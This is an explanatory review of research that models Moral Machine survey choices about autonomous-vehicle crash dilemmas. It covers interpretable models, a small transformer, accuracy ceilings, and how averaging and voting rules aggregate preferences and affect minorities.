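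The largest gap between the formula and the data probably comes from a problem with the data. In this dilemma, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the records, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to let the car kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did. The formula predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, so a researcher who trusted the data would have tried to repair a formula that was roughly right. Chance can't explain the discrepancy, which Agrawal and colleagues call noise. If the true share were 17%, the standard error with 649 independent respondents would be 1.5 percentage points. A recording fault or one visitor answering repeatedly is a more likely explanation.

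The team repeated the comparison four times, adding features after each round. Accuracy on dilemmas not in the training data rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, matching the network's. They also ran an automatic search, starting from all two-way and three-way interactions between the original inputs. The search kept 181 features and reached only 75.8%, less than the first round of inspection by hand. Recognizing a human-against-animal dilemma from the raw inputs requires checking every character, which involves far more than a three-way interaction.

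The final formula has about 210 weights, up from 22, and many make sense only in combination, although Agrawal and colleagues describe it as entirely interpretable. For example, a dog's weight is 0.333 and a man's is 0.339, because other features account for most of the preference for humans. Someone who read the character weights alone would wrongly conclude that people care about dogs and men almost equally.

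### Three interactions and their tests

Patterns found by searching through errors can be accidents of the data, so the team registered its predictions before testing three of its discoveries on 2,086 people recruited through Mechanical Turk.

The first was that people don't extend the preference for humans over animals to criminals. In the Moral Machine data, when the car was heading for the human and there were no signals, 79% spared a man over a dog, but only 44% spared a criminal over a dog. In the experiment, the figures were 85% and 68%. Criminals did worse than a man, an old man and a homeless man in all 18 comparisons. The pattern held up in the new sample, but the gap was smaller and most people saved the criminal, so the criminal's rank below the dog may be peculiar to visitors to the Moral Machine website.

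The second concerned children who cross on red. A weighted sum makes the same prediction for a choice between a boy and an old man as for that choice with an adult man added to each side, since the two additions cancel. But when the boy's side was crossing illegally and the car was heading for the other side, 72% of Moral Machine respondents spared the boy on his own and only 60% spared him with the adult. Agrawal and colleagues infer that people excuse children who break the law but not the adults with them. Their experiment found significant differences in three of the four cases where they expected one. Yet its published figures for this case show the opposite pattern, with 75% sparing the boy alone and 81% sparing him with the adult. Either two column headings are swapped or the experiment contradicts the original finding.

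The third was an asymmetry in how people treat missing signals. When the car was heading for a woman, with a man in the other lane, respondents spared her about as often without signals as they did on average across red and green lights. When it was heading for the man instead, they spared him less often without signals. Moral Machine respondents spared him 19% of the time without signals, compared with an average of 39% with them, and in the experiment the figures were 14% and 25%. The same asymmetry appeared with large people and athletes. A model that treats "no signal" as halfway between legal and illegal will miss this.

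The method originally required millions of answers to train the network and a person to inspect the errors. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) removed the first requirement by fine-tuning a language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, so that it could serve as the reference even for small datasets. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) replaced the person with a second language model that rewrites the formula. After five rounds, its best formulas predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did. Both papers demonstrated the method on choices between products rated by experts. Centaur also predicted choices in a moral experiment outside its training data, but nobody has yet used Centaur to repair a model of vehicle dilemmas.

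### A transformer small enough to take apart

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) tried instead to make the network itself readable. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with only two layers and about 104,000 parameters. Each input encodes a character or circumstance, how many there are, and which outcome it belongs to. The network compares the inputs and produces a probability. They ran every dilemma twice, swapping the outcomes the second time, and averaged the results so that the order made no difference.

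The dataset contained 5.4 million decisions by people who had completed the optional survey. The test set was 1.7 million of these decisions, all about dilemmas absent from the training set. The transformer predicted 77.1% of the test decisions correctly, and larger versions reached at most 77.5%. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those of Agrawal and colleagues, who used only dilemmas without passengers and included respondents whether or not they had completed the survey.

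Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimated how much each character's presence changed the predicted probability of sparing a group, holding group sizes constant.

| Character | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +0.12 |
| Baby in a stroller | +0.11 |
| Girl | +0.09 |
| Boy | +0.08 |
| Ordinary man or woman | −0.01 to −0.02 |
| Homeless person | −0.04 |
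| Cat | −0.05 |
| Elderly woman | −0.06 |
| Criminal | −0.10 |

The top of the list resembles the ranking by Awad and colleagues, but the bottom differs, since their respondents ranked the cat last. Presence in an artificial mixed group is a different measure from a one-to-one comparison. These numbers also describe the transformer's behaviour, not people's.

Goel and colleagues also looked for where these effects arise in the network. They scored each layer by how much its attention weights varied and how closely those weights tracked a given bias. Attention weights control how strongly inputs influence one another. The bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals mostly in the second. They suggest that a single input is enough to identify a criminal, but that the network has to combine several to detect a choice between species.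 That is plausible, though the score is a correlation and doesn't show that either layer causes the bias found there.

The team also tested the transformer by disabling some of its units. They derived a value for each character from the transformer, used a weighted count of the characters to label real dilemmas, and found 45 of 256 units in the second layer that seemed to carry this score. Disabling them reduced the transformer's agreement with the labels only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so most of the calculation must happen elsewhere or have a backup. Always guessing the more common label would score 77.7%, so the intact transformer's 92.1% agreement means that it mostly behaves like a weighted sum of characters.

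### Why accuracy stops near 77%

Such different models may score alike because they are close to the best possible score. Respondents disagree, and a model given only the dilemma has to make the same prediction for everyone who faces it.

Suppose that 100 people judge a dilemma, and 70 spare the boy while 30 spare the man. A model that always predicts "boy" is right 70 times. Predicting "boy" at random 70% of the time does worse, with an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. No rule based on the dilemma alone can beat 70%. If pᵢ is the share who spare the first group in dilemma i, and nᵢ is the number of answers, the ceiling for the whole survey is:

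Best accuracy = Σ nᵢ × max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

If half the answers came from dilemmas that split 70 to 30 and half from dilemmas that split 84 to 16, the ceiling on accuracy would be 77%.

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) estimates such ceilings on accuracy with a lookup table that records the most common answer to each question. It defines a theory's completeness as the theory's improvement over a naive guess divided by the lookup table's improvement. In the later paper by Agrawal and colleagues, the lookup table scored 80.4% and the final formula scored 76.8%. Relative to a coin toss, the formula is (76.8 − 50) / (80.4 − 50) = 88% complete, compared with 72% for free character weights alone.

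The 80.4% is too high, however, because the researchers tested the table on the same answers they used to build it. If only one person has judged a dilemma, the table is always right about it. With three respondents and a true split of 70 to 30, it appears right 79% of the time on average. Fudenberg and colleagues avoid this by testing on held-back answers, which requires many answers to every question. The highest possible accuracy for these dilemmas is probably between the 76.8% that the models achieved and 80.4%, so better features could add at most a few points.

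That ceiling applies to this survey, not to moral judgement in general. It would be higher if more of the dilemmas had near-unanimous answers, or if the models had more information. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that an error is irreducible only relative to what the researcher has measured. In the example above, if the 70 and the 30 firmly disagree, a model that knew who was answering could be right every time, but if all 100 waver, knowing their identities wouldn't help.

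Real respondents are somewhere in between, so the hierarchical model, which uses a person's earlier answers, can do better than one preference vector for everybody. But if 8% to 20% of people reverse a judgement when asked again, as in the trolley retests, even a perfect model of each individual would be right only about 90% to 95% of the time.

Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, demonstrated this second limit with simulated respondents. A model that knew each respondent's exact preference vector still made mistakes, because the simulation added noise to the choices. They also found that adjusting a neural network to eight answers from a respondent did not significantly improve its predictions. Other kinds of personal information may be more useful. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*,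 fitted a hierarchical model to the virtual-reality driving data of Faulhaber and colleagues and predicted 82% of decisions. Including each driver's answers to general ethical questions, such as whether protecting oneself comes before protecting others, raised this to 85.5%, although the result varied considerably with how Sivill divided the data.

### Choices, splits and reasons

Accuracy measures only whether a model picks the more popular side. In the dilemma that splits 70 to 30, a model that gives the boy a 51% chance and one that gives him a 99% chance are both right 70% of the time. The average log-likelihood per answer, where higher is better, distinguishes them.

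| Predicted chance of sparing the boy | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 70% | −0.69 |
| 70% | 70% | −0.61 |
| 99% | 70% | −1.39 |

For many purposes, how people split on a dilemma matters more than what any one person chooses. Someone deciding whether a car should follow public opinion would want to know if the majority is 51% or 99%. Splits are also easier to predict, because disagreement between people doesn't count as error. When Agrawal and colleagues plotted the actual splits against the network's predictions, the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001, almost exactly what perfect predictions would give on average. So a model that is wrong about nearly a quarter of individual answers can still predict the population's splits well.

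Neither kind of success shows why people choose as they do. Sivill objects that these models represent the outcome of a decision but not the deliberation that led to it. The finding about criminals, for example, has more than one possible explanation. Agrawal and colleagues think that respondents deny criminals the protection they give other humans. They argue that any wish to punish is already part of the criminal's own weight, so the extra feature must represent something else. But respondents might think that an innocent dog deserves to live more than a guilty person does. That judgement arises only when the choice is between the two, and it would produce the same choices and the same feature.

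Goel and colleagues' transformer learned which answers are popular. They take its 77% accuracy as a sign that "moral competence" doesn't require a large model, but if the popular answers had been prejudiced, it would have learned them just as readily and scored no lower. The same limitation applies when general-purpose language models are scored against the public's averages, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*.

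## Combining many people's values into one decision rule

Respondents disagree, so even a perfect model of each one wouldn't settle what a vehicle should do. Noothigattu and colleagues handle this disagreement in the last two steps of their four-step system. After collecting the choices and fitting a preference vector to each respondent, they average the vectors, and the vehicle picks the outcome that scores highest under the average. They support the averaging with an argument about probability distributions and the final choice with a theorem about voting. Both proofs are sound, but the voting theorem doesn't use the respondents' own votes.

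### The average vector

If w₁, …, w_N are the preference vectors of N respondents, the average vector is:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

The average weight on "girl", for example, is the mean of everyone's weights on "girl". The team calculates w̄ once, in advance, from all 1,303,778 vectors, so the vehicle only has to store 23 numbers. In an emergency, its software lists the outcomes that are still possible, describes each one by its features x, computes w̄ · x for each, and selects the outcome with the highest value.

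The score w̄ · x is also the average of the individual models' utilities for that outcome. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that averaging is therefore a utilitarian rule, which maximizes average welfare if the fitted utilities measure welfare. The paper's method first rescales every vector to the same length, so that nobody counts for more because their weights are larger. Noothigattu and colleagues average the vectors as fitted, so a respondent can get more influence because they answered consistently or because the fitting software stopped late, and neither is a good reason.

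### Why the team averages

The team describes averaging as a substitute for a better method, in which the system would work out how every respondent ranks the available outcomes and then hold a vote. The vote's input is a preference profile, which lists the share of voters who hold each possible ranking. Each respondent's model gives a probability for each ranking, and the average of these probabilities over all respondents is the mean profile.

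The mean profile is hard to compute because ten outcomes have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and the Thurstone-Mosteller model has no simple formula for the probability of any one of them. A vehicle with failing brakes has only a split second to decide, and Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that consulting more than a million models would take too long. They therefore look for a single vector that can represent all the others.

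They couldn't find a direct way to compute the vector whose rankings best match the mean profile, so they match utilities instead. Their measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse substitute for the other. In respondent i's model, the utility of outcome x is normally distributed with mean wᵢ · x and variance 1/2. The average of N such utilities, drawn independently, is normal with mean w̄ · x and variance 1/(2N). A single model with vector w gives the outcome a utility with mean w · x and variance 1/2. The divergence between the two is:

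KL = (w̄ · x − w · x)² + constant

The constant doesn't depend on w, and the squared term is zero when w = w̄, so the average vector is the best choice for every outcome at once.

This argument considers each outcome separately, but a vote depends on how each person compares one outcome with another. A vector can match the average utility of each of two outcomes without matching the order in which most people rank them. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the utilities as a proxy, and their tests are needed to judge whether it is good enough.

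### Voting rules that disagree

Anyone who wants to decide by vote also has to choose a voting rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates the difficulty with 21 voters and four options:

| Voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

If the four options were possible crashes, the choice of voting rule would determine who dies. Under plurality rule, which counts only first places, A wins with eight votes, although the other 13 voters rank it last. Under Borda count, where a first place among four options is worth three points, B wins with 44 points, ahead of C with 38. Copeland's rule compares the options in pairs and counts how many rivals each one beats. C wins under this rule because a majority prefers it to each of the other three, though it beats B by only 11 votes to 10.

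Noothigattu and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating an electorate. For any set of outcomes, the average vector defines a random utility model, which assigns a probability to every ranking of those outcomes. They treat each probability as a share of the votes, so a ranking with a probability of 25% gets a quarter of them. They then prove that a wide range of voting rules select the same outcome in this electorate.

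The voting rules considered here ignore who cast which vote, and they are also monotonic and neutral. A rule is monotonic if moving a winning option up in some voters' rankings, without changing anything else, never makes it lose and never turns a losing option into a winner. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so if every voter swaps A and B in their ranking, A and B also swap in the result. Plurality, Borda count and Copeland's rule all have these properties.

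### Swap dominance and the theorem

The proof depends on a relation between outcomes that the team calls swap dominance. Outcome A swap-dominates outcome B if, for every ranking that places A above B, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with A and B exchanged.

As an invented example, suppose a car can go left, straight or right, and the average vector gives these outcomes utilities of 1.10, 0.69 and 0. With Gumbel noise, the simulated electorate votes as follows:

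| Left above straight | Share | The two exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, straight, right | 33.3% | Straight, left, right | 25.0% |
| Left, right, straight | 16.7% | Straight, right, left | 8.3% |
| Right, left, straight | 10.0% | Right, straight, left | 6.7% |

The share on the left is larger in every row, so going left swap-dominates going straight. Swap-dominance is a much stronger condition than winning a majority. In the election with 21 voters, C beats B head to head but doesn't swap-dominate it, because seven voters rank the options B, D, C, A and nobody ranks them C, D, B, A.

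The theorem covers models with independent normal or Gumbel noise that has the same spread for every outcome. When such a model generates the electorate, any monotonic and neutral voting rule that ignores voters' identities selects the outcome with the highest utility, either alone or in a tie.

To prove this, Noothigattu and colleagues first show that an outcome with a higher utility swap-dominates one with a lower utility. Let A and B have utilities μ_A and μ_B before noise, with μ_A at least as large, and consider any two totals after noise, s and t, with s the larger. With normal noise of variance 1/2, the probability density for A getting s and B getting t, divided by the density for the reverse, is:

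e^(2(s − t)(μ_A − μ_B))

This ratio is never below 1, so the outcome that is better to begin with is at least as likely to get the higher total. Adding up all the combinations of totals that produce a particular ranking shows that each ranking with A above B is at least as probable as the same ranking with A and B swapped.

Suppose a rule selects B and rejects A even though A swap-dominates B. For each pair of rankings, take the surplus voters who rank A above B. In the first row of the table, these are 8.3% of voters (33.3% minus 25.0%). Raise B in their rankings until it is just below A, then lower A to B's old place. Because the rule is monotonic, B still wins and A still loses. But the votes are now the original ones with A and B exchanged, so a neutral rule must select A. This is a contradiction, so the rule can't select B without A.

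The outcome with the highest utility swap-dominates all the others, so a rule that rejected it would have to reject every outcome, and a voting rule has to select something. The vehicle's software can therefore compute a few utility scores and choose the outcome with the highest, without simulating an election. Plurality, Borda count and Copeland's rule would all select that outcome.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend this agreement to several other kinds of noise and to other rules based on head-to-head contests, such as Kemeny's and Dodgson's. They suggest that a designer can then justify a vehicle's decision by citing the attractive properties of all these rules. This claims too much, because voting rules disagree when voters hold conflicting values, and averaging has removed that conflict before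 the rules apply. The simulated voters all share one set of values and differ only by random noise.

### When an outcome becomes impossible

The reasoning behind the theorem also shows that the system is stable, meaning that removing options that didn't win doesn't change the winner.

Ordinary voting rules can lack this property. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five outcomes X, U, V, Y, W and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. Counting one voter from each half, Borda count gives X six points and Y five, so X wins. If U and V are no longer possible, X gets two points and Y gets three, so the vehicle would switch from X to Y even though it wasn't going to choose U or V. Copeland's rule makes the same switch.

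In the electorate that the average vector generates, removing a losing outcome can't change the winner, because Borda count and Copeland's rule both select the outcome with the highest score, and removing other outcomes doesn't affect that score. The more accurate formula by Agrawal and colleagues doesn't guarantee this, since its features describe pairs of outcomes and it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

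Fioravanti and colleagues illustrate the value of stability with a vehicle that must go straight or swerve, and say it should make the same choice with two passengers as with three. That is reasonable, but stability doesn't guarantee it. Stability applies when some outcomes are removed from the list and the rest stay the same, whereas removing a passenger changes the outcomes themselves.

### Two votes against one

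An invented example shows what the theorem does not cover. Suppose outcomes have only two features, the number of lives saved and the number of children among them. Two people have the preference vector (1, 0), so they care only about the number of lives. A third has the vector (0, 5) and cares only about children. The car can save three adults or one child.

| | Three adults: (3, 0) | One child: (1, 1) |
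|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of the two people with (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Utility for the person with (0, 5) | 0 | 5 |
| Score under the average vector, (0.67, 1.67) | 2.00 | 2.33 |

Two of the three people prefer to save the adults, and every voting rule discussed so far would result in the same choice. However, the average vector gives saving the child a higher score, 2.33 compared with 2.00 for saving the adults.

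The theorem still holds, because it concerns the voters that the average vector generates. With normal noise, 63% of those simulated voters favour the child. But in the mean profile of the three individual models, which Noothigattu and colleagues regard as the ideal, 65% favour the adults. The average vector has reversed the result it was supposed to approximate. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) describe respondents in this system as voting on the parameters of a ranking algorithm, not directly on outcomes.

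The third person's utility difference of 5 outweighs the other two people's differences of 2 combined, but this may only mean that the third person clicked more consistently. Utilities fitted to choices therefore can't show that the third person feels more strongly, so they can't justify using the average on the grounds that a majority vote ignores how much people care.

Rescaling all the vectors to length 1 fixes this case. The third person's vector becomes (0, 1), the average is (0.67, 0.33), and the adults win by 2 to 1. But the underlying problem remains. In a choice between four adults and three children, the rescaled average gives the adults 2.67 and the children 3.00, even though two of the three people still prefer to save four lives. Rescaling also creates new difficulties for minorities, and with or without it, people who know the rule may have a reason to misreport their values.

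Averaging respects unanimity. If every fitted vector scores one outcome above another, so does the average, because the mean of positive differences is positive. A common alternative, pooling everyone's choices and fitting one vector to all of them, lacks this guarantee. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* uses this method for each country. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that with the Bradley-Terry model and many similar methods, the fitted vector can rank an option lower than another even though every voter prefers it. This can happen because the vector is fitted to all pairs of options at once, and getting a unanimous pair wrong can reduce the total error on the rest.

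Ge and colleagues study the training of language models, but their models use the same weighted sums. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, propose restoring unanimity by choosing which comparisons go into the fit. Ge and colleagues also propose requiring that, if the majority's preferences over all pairs form a ranking that some vector could produce, the method return that ranking. Pooled fitting can fail this requirement too, and so does averaging in the example above, where the vector (1, 0) would have reproduced the majority's view exactly.

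### What the 98.2% figure measures

Such reversals may be rare. Noothigattu and colleagues first looked for them with simulated respondents whose true vectors they knew. They chose an outcome from each set of five in two ways, by using the average vector and by taking a Borda count over the mean profile. The two results matched in up to 93.9% of cases as the number of respondents grew. Agreement reached 96.2% with three outcomes instead of five, and 94.7% with twenty features instead of ten.

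The simulation's design favored averaging because it drew the vectors from a bell curve, which is symmetrical around its mean. When a large group with symmetrically distributed vectors chooses between two outcomes, the average and the majority almost always agree. They disagree in the three-person example because one person's vector is far from the other two.

The test on the Moral Machine data doesn't assume any particular distribution. Computing the mean profile of 1.3 million models would have taken too long even offline, so the team estimated it by repeatedly picking a respondent at random and drawing a ranking from that person's fitted model. They then applied Borda count to these rankings and compared the winner with the outcome selected using the average vector. Across 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2% of the time with two outcomes, and agreement fell gradually to 95.1% with ten.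 Picking at random would have matched 50% and 10% of the time, respectively. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from sampling error in the estimated profile.

This is good evidence that averaging loses little of what the individual models contain, at least for the mix of dilemmas in the test. Any method can easily handle cases where nearly everyone agrees, so the figure would probably have been lower if the test had included more cases where people were closely divided. The result also suggests that reversals like the one above are uncommon among the fitted vectors, even though their lengths vary for poor reasons.

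But both sides of the comparison come from the same fitted vectors. If a model misrepresents a respondent, the error enters both the mean profile and the average, so the two can agree perfectly and still be wrong about what people would choose. The 98.2% therefore measures only the loss from averaging, not any loss from fitting 23 weights to 14 answers or from features the models lack. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test the fitting step on the real data, because they don't know which outcome would win if the actual 1.3 million people voted.

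On the project's web page, however, Noothigattu and colleagues write that the system's decision is likely to match the result of asking all 1.3 million voters and combining their opinions. The test doesn't establish that. A stricter test was probably possible, because some dilemmas drew hundreds of answers. Researchers could have compared the majority answer to each of these dilemmas with the average vector's choice. The site assigned dilemmas at random, so the people who saw each one were roughly a random sample of visitors.

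Some indirect evidence supports the web page. A single vector of weights for everybody came close to the best possible accuracy on the pedestrian dilemmas that Agrawal and colleagues studied, so one vector can evidently pick the more popular side most of the time. But they fitted that vector to pooled choices, and an average of 1.3 million poorly determined vectors may not be as accurate.

How much averaging can go wrong also depends on how similar people's vectors are. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) fitted one vector to each of 137 countries in the Moral Machine data and measured the angles between them. If the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, two vectors φ degrees apart agree on (180 − φ)/180 of comparisons. The average angle between two countries was 21 degrees, which corresponds to 88% agreement, and the largest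 was 54 degrees, or 70%. With vectors this similar, averaging, a Borda count over the separate vectors and three other methods produced rankings that the countries agreed with to about the same degree. The methods differed sharply when Baharav and colleagues kept only large women and male executives, the two features that produced the most varied disagreement between countries.

A country's vector combines at least a thousand answers, so countries look more alike than their inhabitants do. In the same study, the vectors of 404 individuals who had judged kidney patients were 57 degrees apart on average, which corresponds to 68% agreement. The features and the people were different, so these figures can't give an exact measure of disagreement among Moral Machine respondents, but they suggest that comparing countries understates how much the choice of method matters.

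### Polling the models instead

Some of the same researchers built a system that uses every voter's individual model. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the version for 412 Food Rescue, which has a few dozen voters and doesn't require split-second decisions. When a donation arrives, each voter's model ranks hundreds of possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Kahng and colleagues write that condensing the models into one, as the vehicle system does, may cause a significant loss of accuracy.

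Without the average vector, the theorem no longer applies and the choice of voting rule matters again. Kahng and colleagues look for a rule that would give the same result with people's true rankings as with predicted ones that contain errors. They prove that if two options' true Borda scores are far enough apart, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order under Borda count shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Copeland's rule and others based on head-to-head majorities lack this property because they count a one-vote majority the same as a landslide. In the election with 21 voters, a single wrong prediction could reverse C's 11-to-10 win over B and make B the Copeland winner. B's six-point lead under Borda count would survive any change to one voter's ranking.

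Borda count might also be fast enough for a vehicle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an option's Borda score is the total number of votes it gets in head-to-head contests, so the software wouldn't need the probability of every ranking. To compare two outcomes, it would only have to multiply the differences between them by each respondent's 23 weights. For 1.3 million respondents, that is about 30 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a small fraction of a second. A vehicle could also store the weights of 1,000 randomly chosen respondents and estimate the vote with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for averaging than Noothigattu and colleagues suggest. A better argument is that anyone can inspect a single list of weights and know that it applies in every case.

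Noothigattu and colleagues also mention the compromise of summarizing the respondents with a small number of vectors instead of one. The example with three people would need only two vectors, (1, 0) with two thirds of the votes and (0, 5) with one third. The car would then save the three adults, as the majority wanted. With more than two outcomes, though, a few groups with conflicting values can produce an election in which plurality, Borda count and Copeland's rule each pick a different winner, and the designer would again have to choose a voting rule.

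## What averaging does to minorities, and the alternatives

In the example with the three adults and the child, averaging overruled the majority. A minority might welcome this, because a group with 30% of the population and settled views of its own could lose every majority vote. Feffer and colleagues calculated that, under averaging, such a group wins less than its proportional share of disputes if everyone reports their values honestly, and may win none if everyone reports strategically.

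### Less than a proportional share

Their model has two groups, and the members of each group share a preference vector of length 1. The system averages the two vectors, weighting each by the size of its group. A dispute is a comparison that the two groups would decide differently.

Suppose 70% of people care only about how many people survive, and 30% care only about how many of the survivors were crossing legally. Their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average is (0.7, 0.3). If a car can spare either three people crossing on red or two crossing on green, these outcomes score 2.1 and 2.0 under the average vector, so the car spares the three on red. With four people on red and three on green, the scores are 2.8 and 3.0, so the car spares the three on green, as the minority prefers. When the two groups disagree, the minority prevails if its utility difference between the outcomes is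 more than 7/3 times the majority's.

How often this happens depends on the mix of dilemmas. Feffer and colleagues assume that differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, so two vectors φ degrees apart again disagree on φ/180 of comparisons. The average disagrees with the majority only in disputes that the minority wins, so:

minority's share of disputes = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

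In the example, the groups' vectors are at right angles and the average is 23.2 degrees from the majority's. The minority therefore wins 23.2/90, or 26%, of disputes.

The share falls as the groups become more opposed. Suppose the majority wants to spare the young, while the minority wants to spare the old and, less strongly, people who cross legally. If their respective weights on youth and legality are (1, 0) and (−0.87, 0.5), the vectors are 150 degrees apart and the average is (0.44, 0.15). Most of the minority's vector cancels some of the majority's weight on youth, which shortens the average but hardly turns it. Only the average's direction affects which outcome scores higher.

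| Angle between the groups | Comparisons in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The shortfall is mild unless the groups are nearly opposite or the minority is small. At 57 degrees, the average angle between individuals in the kidney data, a 30% minority would win about 28% of disputes. A 10% minority would win 7% at 90 degrees and 2% at 150 degrees. In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, which doesn't rescale the vectors, a minority whose members answer less consistently would do worse than the table shows.

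### Reporting values strategically

Now suppose that both groups know the rule and may report any vector of length 1. In the example with survivors and legality, the majority can report (0.90, −0.43), which falsely implies that it would rather spare people who cross illegally. When this is averaged with the minority's honest report of (0, 1), the weights on legality cancel and the result points exactly in the majority's true direction. The minority now loses every dispute, and no other report would help it, because a group with a share α of the population can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)). For a 30% minority this limit is 25.4 degrees, which is exactly the angle between the majority's report and its true direction.

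These two reports form a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither group randomizes and neither would gain by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match the majority's true vector. If the average were anything else, the majority would gain by changing its report, so the reports would not be in equilibrium.

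No pure-strategy equilibrium exists when the groups' true vectors are at least 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)) apart, which is about 155 degrees for a 30% minority and 125 degrees for a 45% one. If the groups are 160 degrees apart, the majority's exaggeration backfires because a 30% minority can pull the average around the other side, to 149 degrees from the minority's own values instead of 160. The majority then has a reason to exaggerate in the opposite direction, and the reports never settle.

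The result assumes that the groups know each other's sizes and values and report vectors directly, whereas real respondents judge dilemmas. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't need to collude, because whatever is best for the group is best for each of them. But one respondent among 1.3 million barely moves the average and has little reason to work out which false answers would help. Visitors to the Moral Machine also had no reason to think they were programming cars. Strategic reporting would be a more serious problem if a government announced that a survey would decide how vehicles behave, because organized campaigns could then tell their supporters how to answer.

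### Medians, lotteries and votes

The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of everyone's weights on each feature separately, is harder to manipulate than an average. In the example, 70% of people have a weight of 1 on survivors and 0 on legality, so the median is the majority's vector. Neither group gains by lying, but the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. With more groups, the median may represent nobody. If three equal groups each care about a different feature, the median weight on all three features is zero, so every option gets the same score.

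Another method, which economists call random dictatorship, is to pick one person at random and use their vector. A 30% minority then wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if they are picked. Feffer and colleagues cite the old objection that this leaves too much to chance. The method also ignores how much is at stake. In the example, a minority member's vector would save one pedestrian crossing on green over ten crossing on red. If each crash used a new random person, the car would do this in 30% of such crashes, whereas the average vector would always save the ten.

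A third possibility is to let each person's model vote on each dilemma as it arises. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences when such votes settle dilemmas with two outcomes, provided that extra support for an outcome never hurts it. Majority voting meets this condition but gives the minority nothing in the two-group example. But real populations split differently on different questions, so someone who loses the vote on age may win on legality. If the car instead selects each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the vote, this is equivalent to picking a new person at random for each crash and following their model.

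| Rule | 30% minority wins, groups at 90° | 30% minority wins, groups at 150° |
|---|---|---|
| Average vector, honest reports | 26% | 12.5% |
| Average vector, strategic equilibrium | 0% | 0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0% | 0% |
| One random person's values | 30% | 30% |
| Majority vote on each dilemma | 0% | 0% |

### Measuring welfare instead of counting disputes

The table treats all disputes as equally important. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measure each person's welfare under a rule, defined as the average utility that the person gains compared with deciding every dilemma by a coin toss. If a dilemma offers outcomes with features x and z, and the rule selects x with probability p, the welfare of a person with preference vector w is:

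U = w · ψ, where ψ is the average of (p − ½)(x − z) over all dilemmas

The vector ψ, the rule's impact, lists how much more of each feature the rule delivers than coin tosses would. It is the same for everyone. Because welfare is a weighted sum of these numbers, a designer can compare rules, or set limits on them, without using the complicated formula that links a model's weights to its behaviour.

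In the example, suppose two dilemmas are equally common: four people crossing on red against three crossing on green, and three on red against one on green. The average vector saves the three on green in the first and the three on red in the second. On average, it saves 0.25 more people per crash than coin tosses would, and 0.5 more legal crossers per crash.

| Rule | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare | Population average |
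|---|---|---|---|
| Average vector | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Majority vote on each dilemma | 0.75 | −1.00 | 0.225 |
| One random person's values | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.090 |

Under random dictatorship, which follows the values of a randomly chosen person, the minority wins its full 30% of disputes but is worse off than it would be with coin tosses. Its chance of winning is the same whether it cares a lot about a dispute or hardly at all. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the average vector always produces the highest average welfare, and that random dictatorship can lose almost all of that welfare when a few people feel strongly and everyone else mildly disagrees. Both results assume that the fitted utilities measure welfare on a scale comparable between people, which choices alone can't establish.

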